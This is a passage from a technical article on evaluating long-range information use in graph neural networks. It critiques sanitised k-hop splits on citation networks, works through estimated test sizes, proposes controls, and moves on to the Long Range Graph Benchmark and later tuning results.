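|---|---|---|
| 3 | selected; bar 1 | selected; bar 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 6 | selected; bar 5, 7 | selected; bar 7, 8, 9 |
| 1 | already barred | already barred |
| 10 | selected; bar 9 | selected; nothing new to bar |
| 2 | selected | already barred |
| 8 | selected | already barred |
| 5 | already barred | already barred |
| 4 | selected | already barred |
| 9 | already barred | already barred |
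| 7 | already barred | already barred |

The pool has six papers at k = 1 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10) and three at k = 2 (3, 6 and 10). The original graph has nine edges, while the graph that joins all pairs within two hops has 21.

The order in which papers are drawn also affects the pool. If paper 1 had been drawn first at k = 1, its four neighbours would have been ruled out and the pool would have been 1, 6, 8 and 10. Adding a well-connected paper rules out more of the others, and such a paper is also more likely to be ruled out itself because a neighbour is already in the pool. Random draws therefore favour papers with few links.

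### How many papers fit

At k = 2, two selected papers cannot share a neighbour, because they would then be two hops apart. Each selected paper therefore needs its neighbours to itself. If $S$ is the pool and $n$ the number of papers in the graph, then

$$\sum_{i\in S}\left(1+\deg(i)\right)\le n$$

where $\deg(i)$ is the number of paper i's neighbours. In the example, the three selected papers and their neighbours account for seven of the ten papers.

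*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists an average of 3.90 neighbours per paper for Cora and 4.50 for PubMed. The edge count from Liu and colleagues gives 2.74 for CiteSeer. If each selected paper in Cora took up 4.90 papers on average, counting itself and its neighbours, and no papers were left over, Cora would have room for 2,708 / 4.90, or about 550 selected papers.

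| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average neighbours per paper | 3.90 | 2.74 | 4.50 |
| Estimated pool at k = 2 | 550 | 890 | 3,590 |
| Papers in the standard split | 1,640 | 1,620 | 1,560 |

PubMed easily has room for a standard-sized split. The estimates for Cora and CiteSeer are far too small for one, though they are probably too low, since random draws tend to pick papers with few links.

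No order of draws could reach 1,640 papers on Cora. Its largest connected piece has 2,485 papers, each with at least one neighbour, so each selection there uses up at least two papers and at most 1,242 can be selected. Adding all 223 papers outside that piece would bring the total to only 1,465.

### The test sizes Rampášek and Wolf used

Rampášek and Wolf give their sanitised splits the same sizes as the standard split, including 1,000 test papers, but a split of those sizes is impossible on Cora at k = 2.

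Readers can work out the real test sizes from the published scores. An accuracy averaged over three runs on n test papers is a whole number of correct predictions divided by 3n. If n is 1,000, the percentage must end in 0, 3 or 7 when rounded to two decimal places. Nearly all the PubMed scores do, and so do nearly all the CiteSeer scores at k = 1. But GAT's score on Cora at k = 1 is 72.08%, which three runs on 1,000 papers cannot produce.

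A test set of 727 papers is the only size up to 1,000 that fits all of Cora's scores at k = 1. At k = 2, the scores fit 348 test papers for Cora and 852 for CiteSeer. A few scores, nearly all of them ChebNet's, fit only as averages of two runs. The scores do not show how large the validation sets were, but Cora's validation set at k = 2 was probably also well below the full 500 papers. With 140 training and 348 test papers, a full validation set would bring the pool to 988 papers, which could have at most 1.7 neighbours on average, less than half Cora's average.

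With 348 test papers, one percentage point is three or four papers. Anyone building such a split should report the size of each part.

### What Rampášek and Wolf ran

They used the same models and training settings as on the standard split but varied the depth, using one or two layers at k = 1 and one to three at k = 2. They made one sanitised split for each dataset and each value of k, and trained each model on it three times with different random seeds. Their averages therefore reduce the effect of randomness in training, but still depend on which papers the single split happens to contain. They stopped at k = 2 because they did not expect papers three or more hops away to be consistently relevant.

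For the hierarchical models, depth means the number of levels of clusters. A one-level HGNet has three message-passing layers because it passes messages between papers, then between clusters, then between papers again. The EdgePool variant forms clusters by merging linked pairs of papers, so its messages can travel four hops with one level: one hop to the other paper in the pair, one to a neighbouring pair, one across that pair and one to a neighbour beyond it. The Louvain variant merges whole communities and can reach farther.

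### Results at k = 1

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with one layer or level and then with two.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 72.08 → 78.50 | 60.63 → 66.37 | 70.33 → 75.87 |
| GCN | 67.90 → 76.71 | 58.00 → 64.23 | 69.97 → 75.83 |
| ChebNet | 60.80 → 71.53 | 53.10 → 62.65 | 69.20 → 73.70 |
| GIN | 67.03 → 67.08 | 52.20 → 54.03 | 61.80 → 73.47 |
| g-U-Net | 78.08 → 77.21 | 63.03 → 60.67 | 75.83 → 75.73 |
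| HGNet (EdgePool) | 77.17 → 75.33 | 64.33 → 62.33 | 77.00 → 75.30 |
| HGNet (Louvain) | 77.12 → 76.85 | 64.10 → 61.70 | 76.30 → 74.17 |
| GCN with virtual node | 67.81 → 34.25 | 58.00 → 30.70 | 69.75 → 48.30 |

With one layer, GAT and GCN are well behind the hierarchical models. A second layer closes most of the gap or reverses it, raising accuracy on Cora by 6.4 points for GAT and 8.8 for GCN. Rampášek and Wolf attribute the gain to the second layer reaching papers two hops away, some of which have training labels. The hierarchical models all lose accuracy with a second level, which Rampášek and Wolf attribute to one level already reaching beyond a paper's direct neighbours.

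They did not run one-layer networks on the standard split, so the table cannot show how much of the one-layer models' weakness comes from sanitising. Li, Han and Wu found a similar rise for GCN without sanitising.

When each model has its better depth, GAT comes first on Cora and CiteSeer. On PubMed, EdgePool leads GAT by 1.1 points.

The virtual node makes almost no difference in a one-layer GCN. This is expected if the node starts out empty, since it needs one layer to collect information from the papers and another to send it back.

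### Results at k = 2

Here the three figures are for one, two and three layers or levels.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 64.66 / 72.51 / 73.37 | 54.26 / 59.35 / 55.87 | 67.37 / 72.80 / 73.10 |
| GCN | 61.30 / 70.59 / 72.03 | 52.11 / 58.26 / 56.96 | 67.03 / 72.07 / 71.30 |
| ChebNet | 53.59 / 69.83 / 72.27 | 49.35 / 55.05 / 55.69 | 66.80 / 69.35 / 71.35 |
| GIN | 59.39 / 62.07 / 60.82 | 48.00 / 43.11 / 40.41 | 63.43 / 66.50 / 68.23 |
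| g-U-Net | 73.47 / 74.43 / 73.66 | 56.26 / 57.32 / 56.06 | 71.67 / 72.37 / 70.63 |
| HGNet (EdgePool) | 71.74 / 73.95 / 72.13 | 57.75 / 56.92 / 56.49 | 71.80 / 72.43 / 72.87 |
| HGNet (Louvain) | 72.03 / 74.90 / 75.38 | 56.42 / 58.41 / 59.86 | 70.67 / 75.07 / 74.30 |

The Louvain variant, a hierarchical model, now has the best score on every dataset. It leads GAT, the best local model, by 75.38% to 73.37% on Cora, 75.07% to 73.10% on PubMed and 59.86% to 59.35% on CiteSeer. With the test sizes worked out above, those leads amount to about seven papers on Cora, 20 on PubMed and four on CiteSeer. The EdgePool variant beats GAT only on Cora, by 0.6 points.

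Rampášek and Wolf write that hierarchical models typically benefit from two or three levels at k = 2, particularly on PubMed. Louvain does on all three datasets, gaining 3.4 to 4.4 points over its one-level version. EdgePool gains about two points on Cora and one on PubMed, but does best with a single level on CiteSeer.

The local models gain most from their second layer. GAT's accuracy on Cora rises by 7.9 points with the second layer and by only 0.9 with the third, even though a test paper's words can affect a training paper's loss only once the model has at least three layers.

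### A second experiment, with 100 splits

*Capturing Graphs with Hypo-Elliptic Diffusions* (Toth, Hacker and colleagues, 2022) used sanitised splits to test G2TN, a model that starts random walks at each paper in the citation network and summarises the words met along the way.

Ordinary averaging over random walks keeps only where each walk ends. If $P$ is the matrix of step probabilities and $X$ holds the papers' word vectors, the average after k steps is $P^kX$. (Here k is the length of the walk.) Toth and colleagues replace the entry $P_{ij}$ with $P_{ij}\,\varphi(x_j)$ in the version they use for citation networks, where

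$$\varphi(x) = \left(1,\; x,\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,x\otimes x,\; \dots\right)$$

and $x\otimes x$ is the table of all products of two entries of $x$. Multiplying these objects along a walk preserves the order of the papers, because $x\otimes y$ and $y\otimes x$ are different tables. On the citation networks, they kept only terms with at most two factors, which record pairs of words and the order in which the walk met them. A second version, G2T(A)N, uses attention to learn which steps a walk should favour.

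The walks have five steps, so one layer reaches five hops, well outside the sanitised area at either value of k. The number of layers in the model is not entirely clear. Toth and colleagues describe a single layer. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (Tóth, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment with the same scores, also describes a single layer in its text but lists four in its table of settings. Four layers would reach 20 hops, more than the greatest distance between any two connected papers in Cora.

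Toth and colleagues drew a new random maximal independent set for each of 100 seeds, so their averages cover many splits, unlike those of Rampášek and Wolf. They used only the largest connected piece of each network, with 20 training and 30 validation papers per class and the rest of the pool for testing. On Cora, training and validation use 350 papers. By the same estimate as before, a pool at k = 2 holds about 490 papers, which leaves only about 140 for testing in each run, or somewhat more if the draws favour papers with few links.

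The table compares their models with the best score they copied from Rampášek and Wolf. The first column of results comes from ordinary random splits of the same largest pieces, and they copied no scores for it. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary split | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | G2TN | 82.6 ± 1.0 | 81.8 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 2.8 |
| | G2T(A)N | 82.0 ± 1.1 | 80.9 ± 1.4 | 78.3 ± 2.9 |
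| | Best copied score | – | 78.5 (GAT) | 75.4 (Louvain) |
| CiteSeer | G2TN | 69.4 ± 1.0 | 68.1 ± 1.3 | 63.6 ± 1.8 |
| | G2T(A)N | 68.2 ± 1.3 | 66.6 ± 1.4 | 62.2 ± 1.9 |
| | Best copied score | – | 66.4 (GAT) | 59.9 (Louvain) |
| PubMed | G2TN | 78.8 ± 1.9 | 78.7 ± 1.9 | 77.1 ± 1.7 |
| | G2T(A)N | 78.0 ± 1.9 | 77.5 ± 2.0 | 76.3 ± 1.6 |
| | Best copied score | – | 77.0 (EdgePool) | 75.1 (Louvain) |

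G2TN scores highest in every sanitised setting, by 1.7 to 4.0 points. Toth and colleagues attribute this to the five-step walks, which pick up information from outside the sanitised area.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the copied scores come from different splits. Rampášek and Wolf used the whole of each network, including the third of CiteSeer that lies outside its largest connected component, and a single split for each setting. Toth and colleagues did not run GCN, GAT or HGNet on their own sanitised splits. The choice of which papers in the network to include can alone change a score by a couple of points. A two-layer GCN scored 70.0% on CiteSeer in Rampášek and Wolf's standard-split experiment, against 71.9% in the ordinary-split results that Toth and colleagues quote for the largest component. Toth and colleagues did favour the older models in one respect, by taking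 each one's best test score at any depth.

The most striking change is on CiteSeer, where G2TN is 2.5 points behind GCN on ordinary splits of the largest piece but 3.9 points ahead of the copied GCN score at k = 1. Longer walks could explain the reversal, but so could the change of split.

Toth and colleagues also report that all the older models lose accuracy sharply as k increases, while their own models lose much less. Their figures support this for GCN and GAT but not for HGNet with Louvain clusters. Between k = 1 and k = 2, this version of HGNet loses 1.7 points on Cora, 4.2 on CiteSeer and 1.2 on PubMed, while G2TN, one of their own models, loses more on each dataset (2.4, 4.5 and 1.6).

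Sanitised splits do not seem to have become a common test since then. *RAwR* (2026), which proposes a way of adding nodes or edges to a graph to improve message passing, still uses Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed among its nine main datasets. To test long-range propagation, it uses ECHO, a collection of small synthetic graphs designed for that purpose.

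## Reading the results of a sanitised split

Rampášek and Wolf conclude that local homophily in citation networks is so strong that their splits with k above 2 cannot test whether a model uses long-range information. At k = 2, the nearest training paper is at least three hops away, so a good score could show at most that a model uses information from about three hops away.

A good score need not show even that much, because the words of nearby papers stay in the graph. A two-layer GCN can learn which words go with which topic from training papers anywhere in the graph, then classify a test paper from its own words and those of papers within two hops. Raising k doesn't prevent this, because k sets the distance to the nearest label rather than the distance the task requires.

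### What the second layer adds

Rampášek and Wolf explain the large gain from a second layer at k = 1 by its reach: two layers bring some training papers within range of the test papers. If that were the main reason, the gain should shrink at k = 2, where two layers no longer reach any training paper. Their own scores give these gains in percentage points:

| Gain from the second layer | k = 1 | k = 2 |
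|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| GCN, PubMed | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| GAT, Cora | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| GAT, PubMed | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The average is 6.4 points at k = 1 and 6.5 at k = 2. At k = 2, the third layer is the first to reach a training paper, and adding it lowers accuracy by half a point on average across the same six cases.

GCN's second layer has almost the same effect on Cora without sanitising. Li, Han and Wu measured a gain of 9.0 points. They attribute it to smoothing, in which a second round of averaging makes papers on the same topic look more alike. This explanation doesn't depend on nearby labels, and it fits the sanitised results better than Rampášek and Wolf's does.

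The comparison isn't conclusive. The test papers at k = 2 differ from those at k = 1, and a larger benefit from smoothing could hide a smaller benefit from labels. The unsanitised figures also come from another implementation.

### Own words within L hops, shared words within 2L

A k-hop split does not fully separate test papers from training papers. With L message-passing layers, the loss of a training paper depends on the words of all papers within L hops of it, so a test paper's words affect that loss only if the two papers are at most L hops apart. But the test paper's prediction depends on all papers within L hops of it too. The two receptive fields overlap whenever the papers are at most 2L hops apart, because a paper near the middle of the shortest path between them belongs to both.

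| Split | Layers | Can a test paper's own words enter a training loss? | Can a test and a training paper share inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | no | yes, at 2 hops |
| k = 1 | 2 | yes, at 2 hops | yes, at 2 to 4 hops |
| k = 2 | 1 | no | no |
| k = 2 | 2 | no | yes, at 3 or 4 hops |
| k = 2 | 3 | yes, at 3 hops | yes, at 3 to 6 hops |

The effect of a shared paper is easy to calculate for a one-layer GCN. Let t be a training paper and v a test paper. Write $x_j$ for the word vector of paper j and $s_{vj}$ for the weight that GCN gives paper j when it computes the output of v. After one gradient step on the loss of t, with learning rate η, the class scores of v change by

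$$\Delta z_v = \eta \sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{vi}\,s_{tj}\,(x_i\cdot x_j)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

Here i runs over v and its neighbours, and j over t and its neighbours. The vector $y_t$ has a 1 for the true topic of t and 0 elsewhere, and $p_t$ holds the predicted probabilities. The last factor therefore raises the score of t's topic and lowers the others. The product $x_i\cdot x_j$ counts the words that papers i and j have in common. A paper has all its words in common with itself, so a neighbour shared by v and t contributes a large term.

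Suppose A cites B and B cites C, with A in training and C in the test set, which is allowed at k = 1. Suppose also that B contains 20 dictionary words and no two of the papers share a word. The weights linking A to B and C to B are both $1/\sqrt{6}$, so the step changes C's scores by 20/6, or about 3.3, times $\eta(y_A - p_A)$, all of it through B. If A and C were three hops apart, again with no shared words, the change would be zero.

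Full separation requires k to be at least 2L, which is 4 for a two-layer network. PubMed might be large enough for such a split. On Cora, the pool is already too small for a full test set at k = 2, and it would shrink further at k = 4.

An evaluator could measure imprinting more directly by replacing the test papers' words with zeros during training and restoring them for prediction. If accuracy barely changed, the test papers' presence in the training loss would matter little at any distance. However, zeroing the words would also remove some of the training papers' context.

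### Which papers end up in the split

Random draws can be strongly biased towards papers with few links. A paper is certain to enter the pool if it is drawn before every other paper within k hops of it. At k = 1, this gives a paper with one neighbour at least a 50% chance of selection, while a paper with ten neighbours is guaranteed only a 9% chance. The most connected paper in Cora has 168 neighbours, according to Liang and colleagues, and it is ruled out as soon as any of them enters the pool.

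A test set full of poorly connected papers could favour wide-reaching models even if the distance to labels made no difference. When a paper has few neighbours, a one-layer network has little to average over, so adding information from farther away can remove more noise. Ordinary splits provide some evidence of this. Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, grouped the test papers of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed by number of neighbours and found that models tended to predict well-connected papers more accurately. The trend was inconsistent, and it was weak for APPNP, which spreads predictions widely through the graph. Having many poorly connected papers in the test set should therefore reduce APPNP's accuracy less than a GCN's.

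The control would be a set of random splits of the same size as the sanitised one. For each paper in the sanitised training, validation and test sets, the evaluator draws another paper with the same topic and number of neighbours, ignoring how close the drawn papers are to one another. If a wide-reaching model has the same lead on the matched splits, the lead doesn't come from removing nearby labels. Neither Rampášek and Wolf nor Toth and colleagues ran such a control.

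It may also be worth matching homophily, the share of a node's neighbours with the same label. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, held each model fixed and drew random splits. The average homophily of the test nodes explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. They then built splits by sorting nodes by homophily and then by class, and dealing them out in turn. Accuracy varied less between these splits than between random ones on most of their 15 datasets. A sanitised split is not balanced this way, and a paper with a single neighbour has a homophily of either 0 or 1.

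Shortest distance is also a crude measure of how close a test paper is to the labels. Han and colleagues define a label proximity score,

$$\mathrm{LPS}_i = \sum_{j\in \text{training}} P_{ij}, \qquad P = \left(I-(1-\alpha)\hat{A}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised matrix of links and α is the chance that a random walker returns to its starting paper at each step. The score adds up proximity to every labelled paper, so it is higher when there are many short routes to many labels. It tracked accuracy more consistently than the distance to the nearest label did. Two test papers can both be three hops from the nearest training paper and still have very different scores, so a k-hop split leaves much of this variation uncontrolled.

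### A network that sees only words

Because the test papers change with k, a fall in accuracy between k = 1 and k = 2 may just mean that the second set is harder. A features-only network, which classifies each paper from its own words, would help detect this. If its accuracy fell as much as a GCN's, the fall would have little to do with message passing. Either network's accuracy could fall somewhat even if the two sets were equally hard, because linked papers tend to use similar words and sanitising removes the training examples most similar to the test papers.

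The lack of this baseline matters most on CiteSeer. Rampášek and Wolf's best score there at k = 2 is 59.9%, from the Louvain version of HGNet. Shchur and colleagues used only the words and got 61.0% from logistic regression and 59.1% from a small neural network, on ordinary splits of CiteSeer's largest connected component. The scores are not directly comparable because the splits differ, but they leave it unclear whether any model in Rampášek and Wolf's sanitised CiteSeer experiment gained anything from the citations. On PubMed, the one-layer GCN's 67.0% at k = 2 is also below the 70.0% that Shchur and colleagues' features-only network reached on ordinary splits.

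*Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that graph benchmarks always report a features-only baseline. Katsman (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, found that a well-tuned features-only network came close to graph models on five of seven widely used datasets. Using this baseline on sanitised splits is still only a proposal.

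### Separating reach from capacity

An extra layer extends a network's reach by one hop, but it also adds trained weights and another nonlinear step. Li, Han and Wu's results on Cora give a rough idea of how much these additions matter. A second layer raised the accuracy of their features-only network, which doesn't use the graph, from 53.1% to 55.9%, a gain of 2.8 points. A second GCN layer added 9.0 points, so perhaps a third of that gain had nothing to do with reaching more papers.

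The comparison between local and hierarchical models has the same problem. A one-level HGNet has three message-passing layers, with separate weights for the links between papers and clusters, while a one-layer GCN has a single weight matrix. One level is also enough to reach past the sanitised area at k = 2, so HGNet's gains from a second or third level need another explanation.

The remedy is to keep the depth fixed and limit how many hops away a model can draw information from. Liang and colleagues did this on their city road networks, giving each 16-layer model only the nodes within 2, 4, 8 or 16 hops of the junctions it was classifying. Accuracy rose with the limit for every model, and the gain could not come from extra weights because the depth stayed the same. Accuracy barely rose between 8 and 16 hops, however, and they suspect that information leaked in from beyond the limit. They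 processed 20,000 junctions at a time, and when the neighbourhoods of two junctions overlap, a 16-layer model can pass information from one into the other.

On a citation network, an evaluator could avoid the leak by letting only the first H layers combine information from neighbours and making the remaining layers act on each paper separately. The models would then have the same number of layers and weights at every H. Bianchi (2026) proves in *Reachability is not enough* that a network's reach is at most the number of steps that cross an edge, however many other operations it contains. On a k = 2 split, the informative comparison is between H = 2 and H = 3 or more.

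The control is even simpler for G2TN. The number of weights in one of its layers does not depend on the length of its random walks, so Toth and colleagues could have compared five-step walks with two-step walks in otherwise identical models. They tried walks of 2, 5 and 10 steps when tuning on a molecular dataset but report no such comparison for the sanitised splits. Without that comparison, Tóth's thesis overstates the result when it claims that the experiment demonstrates the use of long-range information. The result could also arise because a five-step walk collects more from papers one and two hops away, or because G2TN records pairs of words that a GCN's averaging discards.

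### Whether a two-point lead can carry a ranking

The leads of HGNet's Louvain version over GAT at k = 2 come from three training runs on one split. Repeating the training on the same split captures only a small part of the uncertainty. In Shchur and colleagues' experiments, GCN's accuracy on PubMed had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the standard split and 2.9 points across 100 random splits. Vinas and Amini also note that one cannot attach an uncertainty to a single split.

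The standard deviations that Toth and colleagues report for G2TN at k = 2 give a rough estimate of how much one model's lead over another varies across splits. If two models' scores each have standard deviation σ and their correlation across splits is ρ, the lead has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The correlation is unknown, so the table shows results for a moderate and a high value of ρ, under the assumption that the scores of HGNet and GAT vary as much as those of G2TN.

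| Dataset | Louvain's lead over GAT | Standard deviation of the lead, ρ = 0.5 | Standard deviation of the lead, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| CiteSeer | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| PubMed | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The CiteSeer lead is too small to show that either model is better. Another split could easily reverse the Cora lead. The PubMed lead would be fairly convincing if changing the split affected both models in nearly the same way, but it comes from a single draw of 60 training papers. Each lead is also the difference between the two models' best test scores at any depth, and choosing the depth by test score adds some luck to the winner's score.

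The Louvain version of HGNet wins on all three datasets, which would be unlikely if the better models were equally good. But the EdgePool version can also reach past the sanitised area, and it trails GAT on CiteSeer and PubMed. The results therefore give some reason to think that Louvain clustering helps on these splits, but they do not show that hierarchical models are generally better than local ones.

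More splits would settle the matter with little extra computation. With a standard deviation of 2.8 points, a true lead of 2 points would be three standard errors from zero after about 18 splits. A half-point lead on CiteSeer would need about 50 splits to reach two standard errors. These estimates are optimistic because splits of one graph reuse the same papers. Every model has to run on every split, and the evaluator should average the training runs within each split before comparing models. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) does this on ordinary splits and reports that small differences between methods changed sign between splits on two of its datasets.

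### Masking the distant papers

Unlike these controls, masking shows directly whether a trained model's predictions depend on distant papers. The evaluator trains the model as usual, removes or replaces the words of all papers more than two hops from a test paper, and checks whether the prediction gets worse.

Bianchi ran a test of this kind on molecules, with models that predict the electric charge of each atom. The test used pairs of atoms from different molecules whose surroundings were identical to the models within two, three or four bonds. Each trained model had to pick the atom with the larger charge, once with both complete molecules and once with everything outside the matched surroundings removed, when it could only guess. The best model, a graph transformer called GRIT, chose correctly 69% of the time with the complete molecules and 50% with the rest removed. The extra accuracy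 must have come from more distant parts of the molecule.

Exact matches will be rare in Cora, where each paper has 1,433 word features. A workable version would compare accuracy on the same test papers before and after masking the words of distant papers. Setting those words to zero could lower accuracy just because the model wasn't trained on blank papers, so replacing them with the words of randomly chosen papers is safer. The replacements could still lower accuracy by adding misleading evidence. Retraining the model with the distant papers' words masked would show whether it can be equally accurate without them. As with the other controls, nobody seems to have tried this on a sanitised citation split.

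### What a positive or a negative result would license

A model might beat well-tuned two-layer networks across many k = 2 splits, then lose its lead when the evaluator caps its reach at two hops or masks everything farther away. The evaluator could then conclude that, on Cora or PubMed with 20 labels per topic and none within two hops of a test paper, this model gets useful information from papers at least three hops away. This would not show that the task needs those papers, since a better local model might catch up, nor would it show whether information ten hops away is useful. If the lead survived the cap and the masking, the model would be making better use of nearby papers. The published results lack these checks, so they support only the narrower statement that some wide-reaching models scored well on sanitised splits.

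A negative result is harder to interpret. A wide-reaching model may fail to beat a GCN because distant papers add little information, because it never learned to use them, or because 348 test papers are too few to detect a small gain. If masking leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, the evaluator can reject the claim that its score on that dataset depends on distant papers. The same model might still use distant nodes well on a graph where the labels depend on them.

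## Switching to the Long Range Graph Benchmark

Sanitised splits move the labels away from the test papers, but they cannot make a paper's topic depend on distant papers. An evaluator who wants a task that needs distant information has to change the data. *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (LRGB; Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues, 2022) introduced five datasets for this purpose, two made from images and three from molecules. Rampášek and Wolf, who had built the sanitised splits a year earlier, both contributed to it. LRGB soon became the usual benchmark for models said to use long-range information.

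### Three signs that a task is long-range

Dwivedi and colleagues looked for three features when they chose the datasets.

Graph size is one factor in whether a benchmark can test the use of long-range information. A few layers of message passing cover a small graph, so a model with a wider reach has little advantage. ZINC, a popular set of small molecules, has at most 37 atoms per graph. But large graphs alone are not enough. MalNet-Tiny has graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, yet connecting every node in a graph to every other barely improves accuracy.

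The nature of the task also matters. In ZINC, the quantity to predict depends on small structures within the molecule, and models that count these structures do no better when they also count ones with more than seven atoms. A long-range task should depend on nodes well outside a node's local neighbourhood.

The third is the contribution of global structure. A task is a good candidate if models do better with positional encodings (extra features that describe a node's place in the graph) or if the answer depends on a distance.

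Dwivedi and colleagues call these factors "implications" of long-range dependence and say they did not aim for provable cases, which they expected to produce toy datasets. They are bolder in their conclusion, where they hope the benchmark will give "an accurate ranking" of how well models capture long-range interactions.

### The five datasets

| | PascalVOC-SP | COCO-SP | PCQM-Contact | Peptides-func | Peptides-struct |
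|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | label image regions | label image regions | find touching atoms | predict functions | predict 3D shape |
| Metric | macro F1 | macro F1 | mean reciprocal rank | average precision | mean absolute error |
| Graphs | 11,355 | 123,286 | 529,434 | 15,535 | 15,535 |
| Average nodes | 479 | 477 | 30 | 151 | 151 |
| Average distance between two nodes | 10.7 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
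| Average diameter | 27.6 | 27.4 | 9.9 | 57.0 | 57.0 |

Lower is better for mean absolute error, and higher is better for the other metrics.

In the two image datasets, an algorithm divides each photograph into at most 500 regions. Each region is a node, and edges join regions that share a border. A region's features are 12 colour statistics and its position in the image. The model classifies each region by the object it belongs to, with 21 classes in PascalVOC-SP and 81 in COCO-SP. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages over the classes.

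The two peptide datasets contain the same 15,535 molecules. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. In each graph, the nodes are a peptide's non-hydrogen atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. The task in Peptides-func is to predict which of ten functions a peptide has, such as killing bacteria or viruses. The task in Peptides-struct is to predict 11 properties of its three-dimensional shape, including its length and how close it is to a sphere. Each property has a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation.

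The task in PCQM-Contact is to predict which atoms of a molecule touch when it folds. A pair counts as a contact if the atoms are less than 3.5 ångströms apart in space (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) but more than five hops apart in the graph. The spatial limit is just wide enough to include hydrogen bonds. The five-hop rule excludes pairs that are close only because a few bonds connect them, since those would be trivial to predict.

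That rule fixes the distance between the two atoms, but not how far information has to travel through the network. The model computes a vector for each atom and scores a pair by the dot product of the two vectors, so it can compare distant atoms without passing any messages between them. With five layers, each vector also covers everything within five hops of its atom, so the two vectors together cover the whole path between atoms up to ten hops apart. The average molecule is about ten hops across.

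### The original evidence

Dwivedi and colleagues gave every model about 500,000 trainable parameters and trained each with four random seeds. The message-passing networks had eight layers on the images and five on the molecules, and the graph transformers had four. The table shows the main results. GatedGCN is a message-passing network that learns how much information to let through each edge, and SAN is a graph transformer. Both were tested in versions with different positional encodings or none, and the table gives the better score for each.

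| Model | PascalVOC-SP | COCO-SP | PCQM-Contact | Peptides-func | Peptides-struct (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.1268 | 0.0841 | 0.3234 | 0.5930 | 0.3496 |
| GatedGCN | 0.2873 | 0.2641 | 0.3242 | 0.6069 | 0.3357 |
| Basic transformer | 0.2694 | 0.2618 | 0.3174 | 0.6326 | 0.2529 |
| SAN | 0.3230 | 0.2592 | 0.3350 | 0.6439 | 0.2545 |

On Peptides-struct, the basic transformer's error was 28% lower than GCN's. The results on the other datasets are less clear. GatedGCN beat the basic transformer on both image datasets and on PCQM-Contact. It also had the highest score of any model on COCO-SP, where SAN did not finish training within the 60-hour limit.

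Further support came from five-layer GCNs, which did much better than two-layer ones of the same size, scoring 0.5930 against 0.4566 on Peptides-func and 0.3234 against 0.1939 on PCQM-Contact. On Cora, by contrast, GCN does best with about two layers. The improvement suggests that two hops are too few, although the extra nonlinear steps may also have helped. It is only weak evidence that long distances matter. A peptide's backbone has three atoms per amino acid, so five hops along it reach less than two amino acids away, in molecules that average 57 hops across.

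Positional encodings, which were part of the third criterion, hardly helped the deeper networks. On PascalVOC-SP they changed GatedGCN's score from 0.2873 to 0.2860. They helped two-layer networks more, raising GatedGCN's score from 0.5073 to 0.5812 on Peptides-func. That encoding records how likely a random walk of up to 16 steps is to return to its starting atom. A walk that returns within 16 steps can get at most eight hops away, so this gain is not evidence that the network used very distant information either.

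Dwivedi and colleagues also examined the attention weights of trained transformers on 128 test graphs per dataset. The models gave weight to nodes well beyond immediate neighbours. On the peptides, the average weight fell roughly linearly with distance, while on an older dataset of handwritten digits most of it was within four hops. The researchers say this is not sufficient proof by itself. A model can attend to a distant node without its prediction depending much on that node, so evaluators also measure influence directly ("Measuring how far influence reaches in a trained model").

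### From a gap between models to a claim about the task

The main argument for LRGB uses differences in how architectures perform to draw a conclusion about the data. On the peptide tasks, transformers with access to the whole graph scored higher than message-passing networks limited to five hops. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that long-range dependencies are "a must" for doing well on these tasks.

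The conclusion follows only if graph transformers score higher because of their reach, but they differ from GCNs in many other ways. They process information from the whole graph through several nonlinear layers, they usually use positional encodings, and their designers may have tuned them more carefully. Any of these could produce a higher score on a task that needs no distant information.

Even the original scores give reason for doubt. On Peptides-func, GCN fitted the training data better than the basic transformer did, with an average precision of 0.8840 against 0.8438, and fell behind only on the test data. This does not prove that GCN had all the information it needed, because a network can memorise its training examples. But the transformer's advantage was in generalising to new peptides, and GCN's lack of distant information is only one possible cause.

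### How tuning closed the peptide gap

In *Where Did the Gap Go?* (2023), Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues tested whether the message-passing networks had been set up badly. They retrained three of these networks, GCN, GatedGCN and GINE, as well as GPS, a graph transformer that combines message passing and attention in every layer.

They kept the limit of 500,000 parameters. Starting from a default configuration, they varied one setting at a time, including the number of layers, the learning rate, the positional encoding and the depth of the prediction head (the final part of the network, which produces the answer). They then tried the best values together, chose the configuration with the best validation score and trained it with four seeds. They also changed the training schedule and repaired GCN's skip connections, which had not bypassed the nonlinear step in each layer.

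The table gives the originally published score, then the score after tuning.

| Model | PascalVOC-SP | COCO-SP | Peptides-func | Peptides-struct (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.1268 → 0.2078 | 0.0841 → 0.1338 | 0.5930 → 0.6860 | 0.3496 → 0.2460 |
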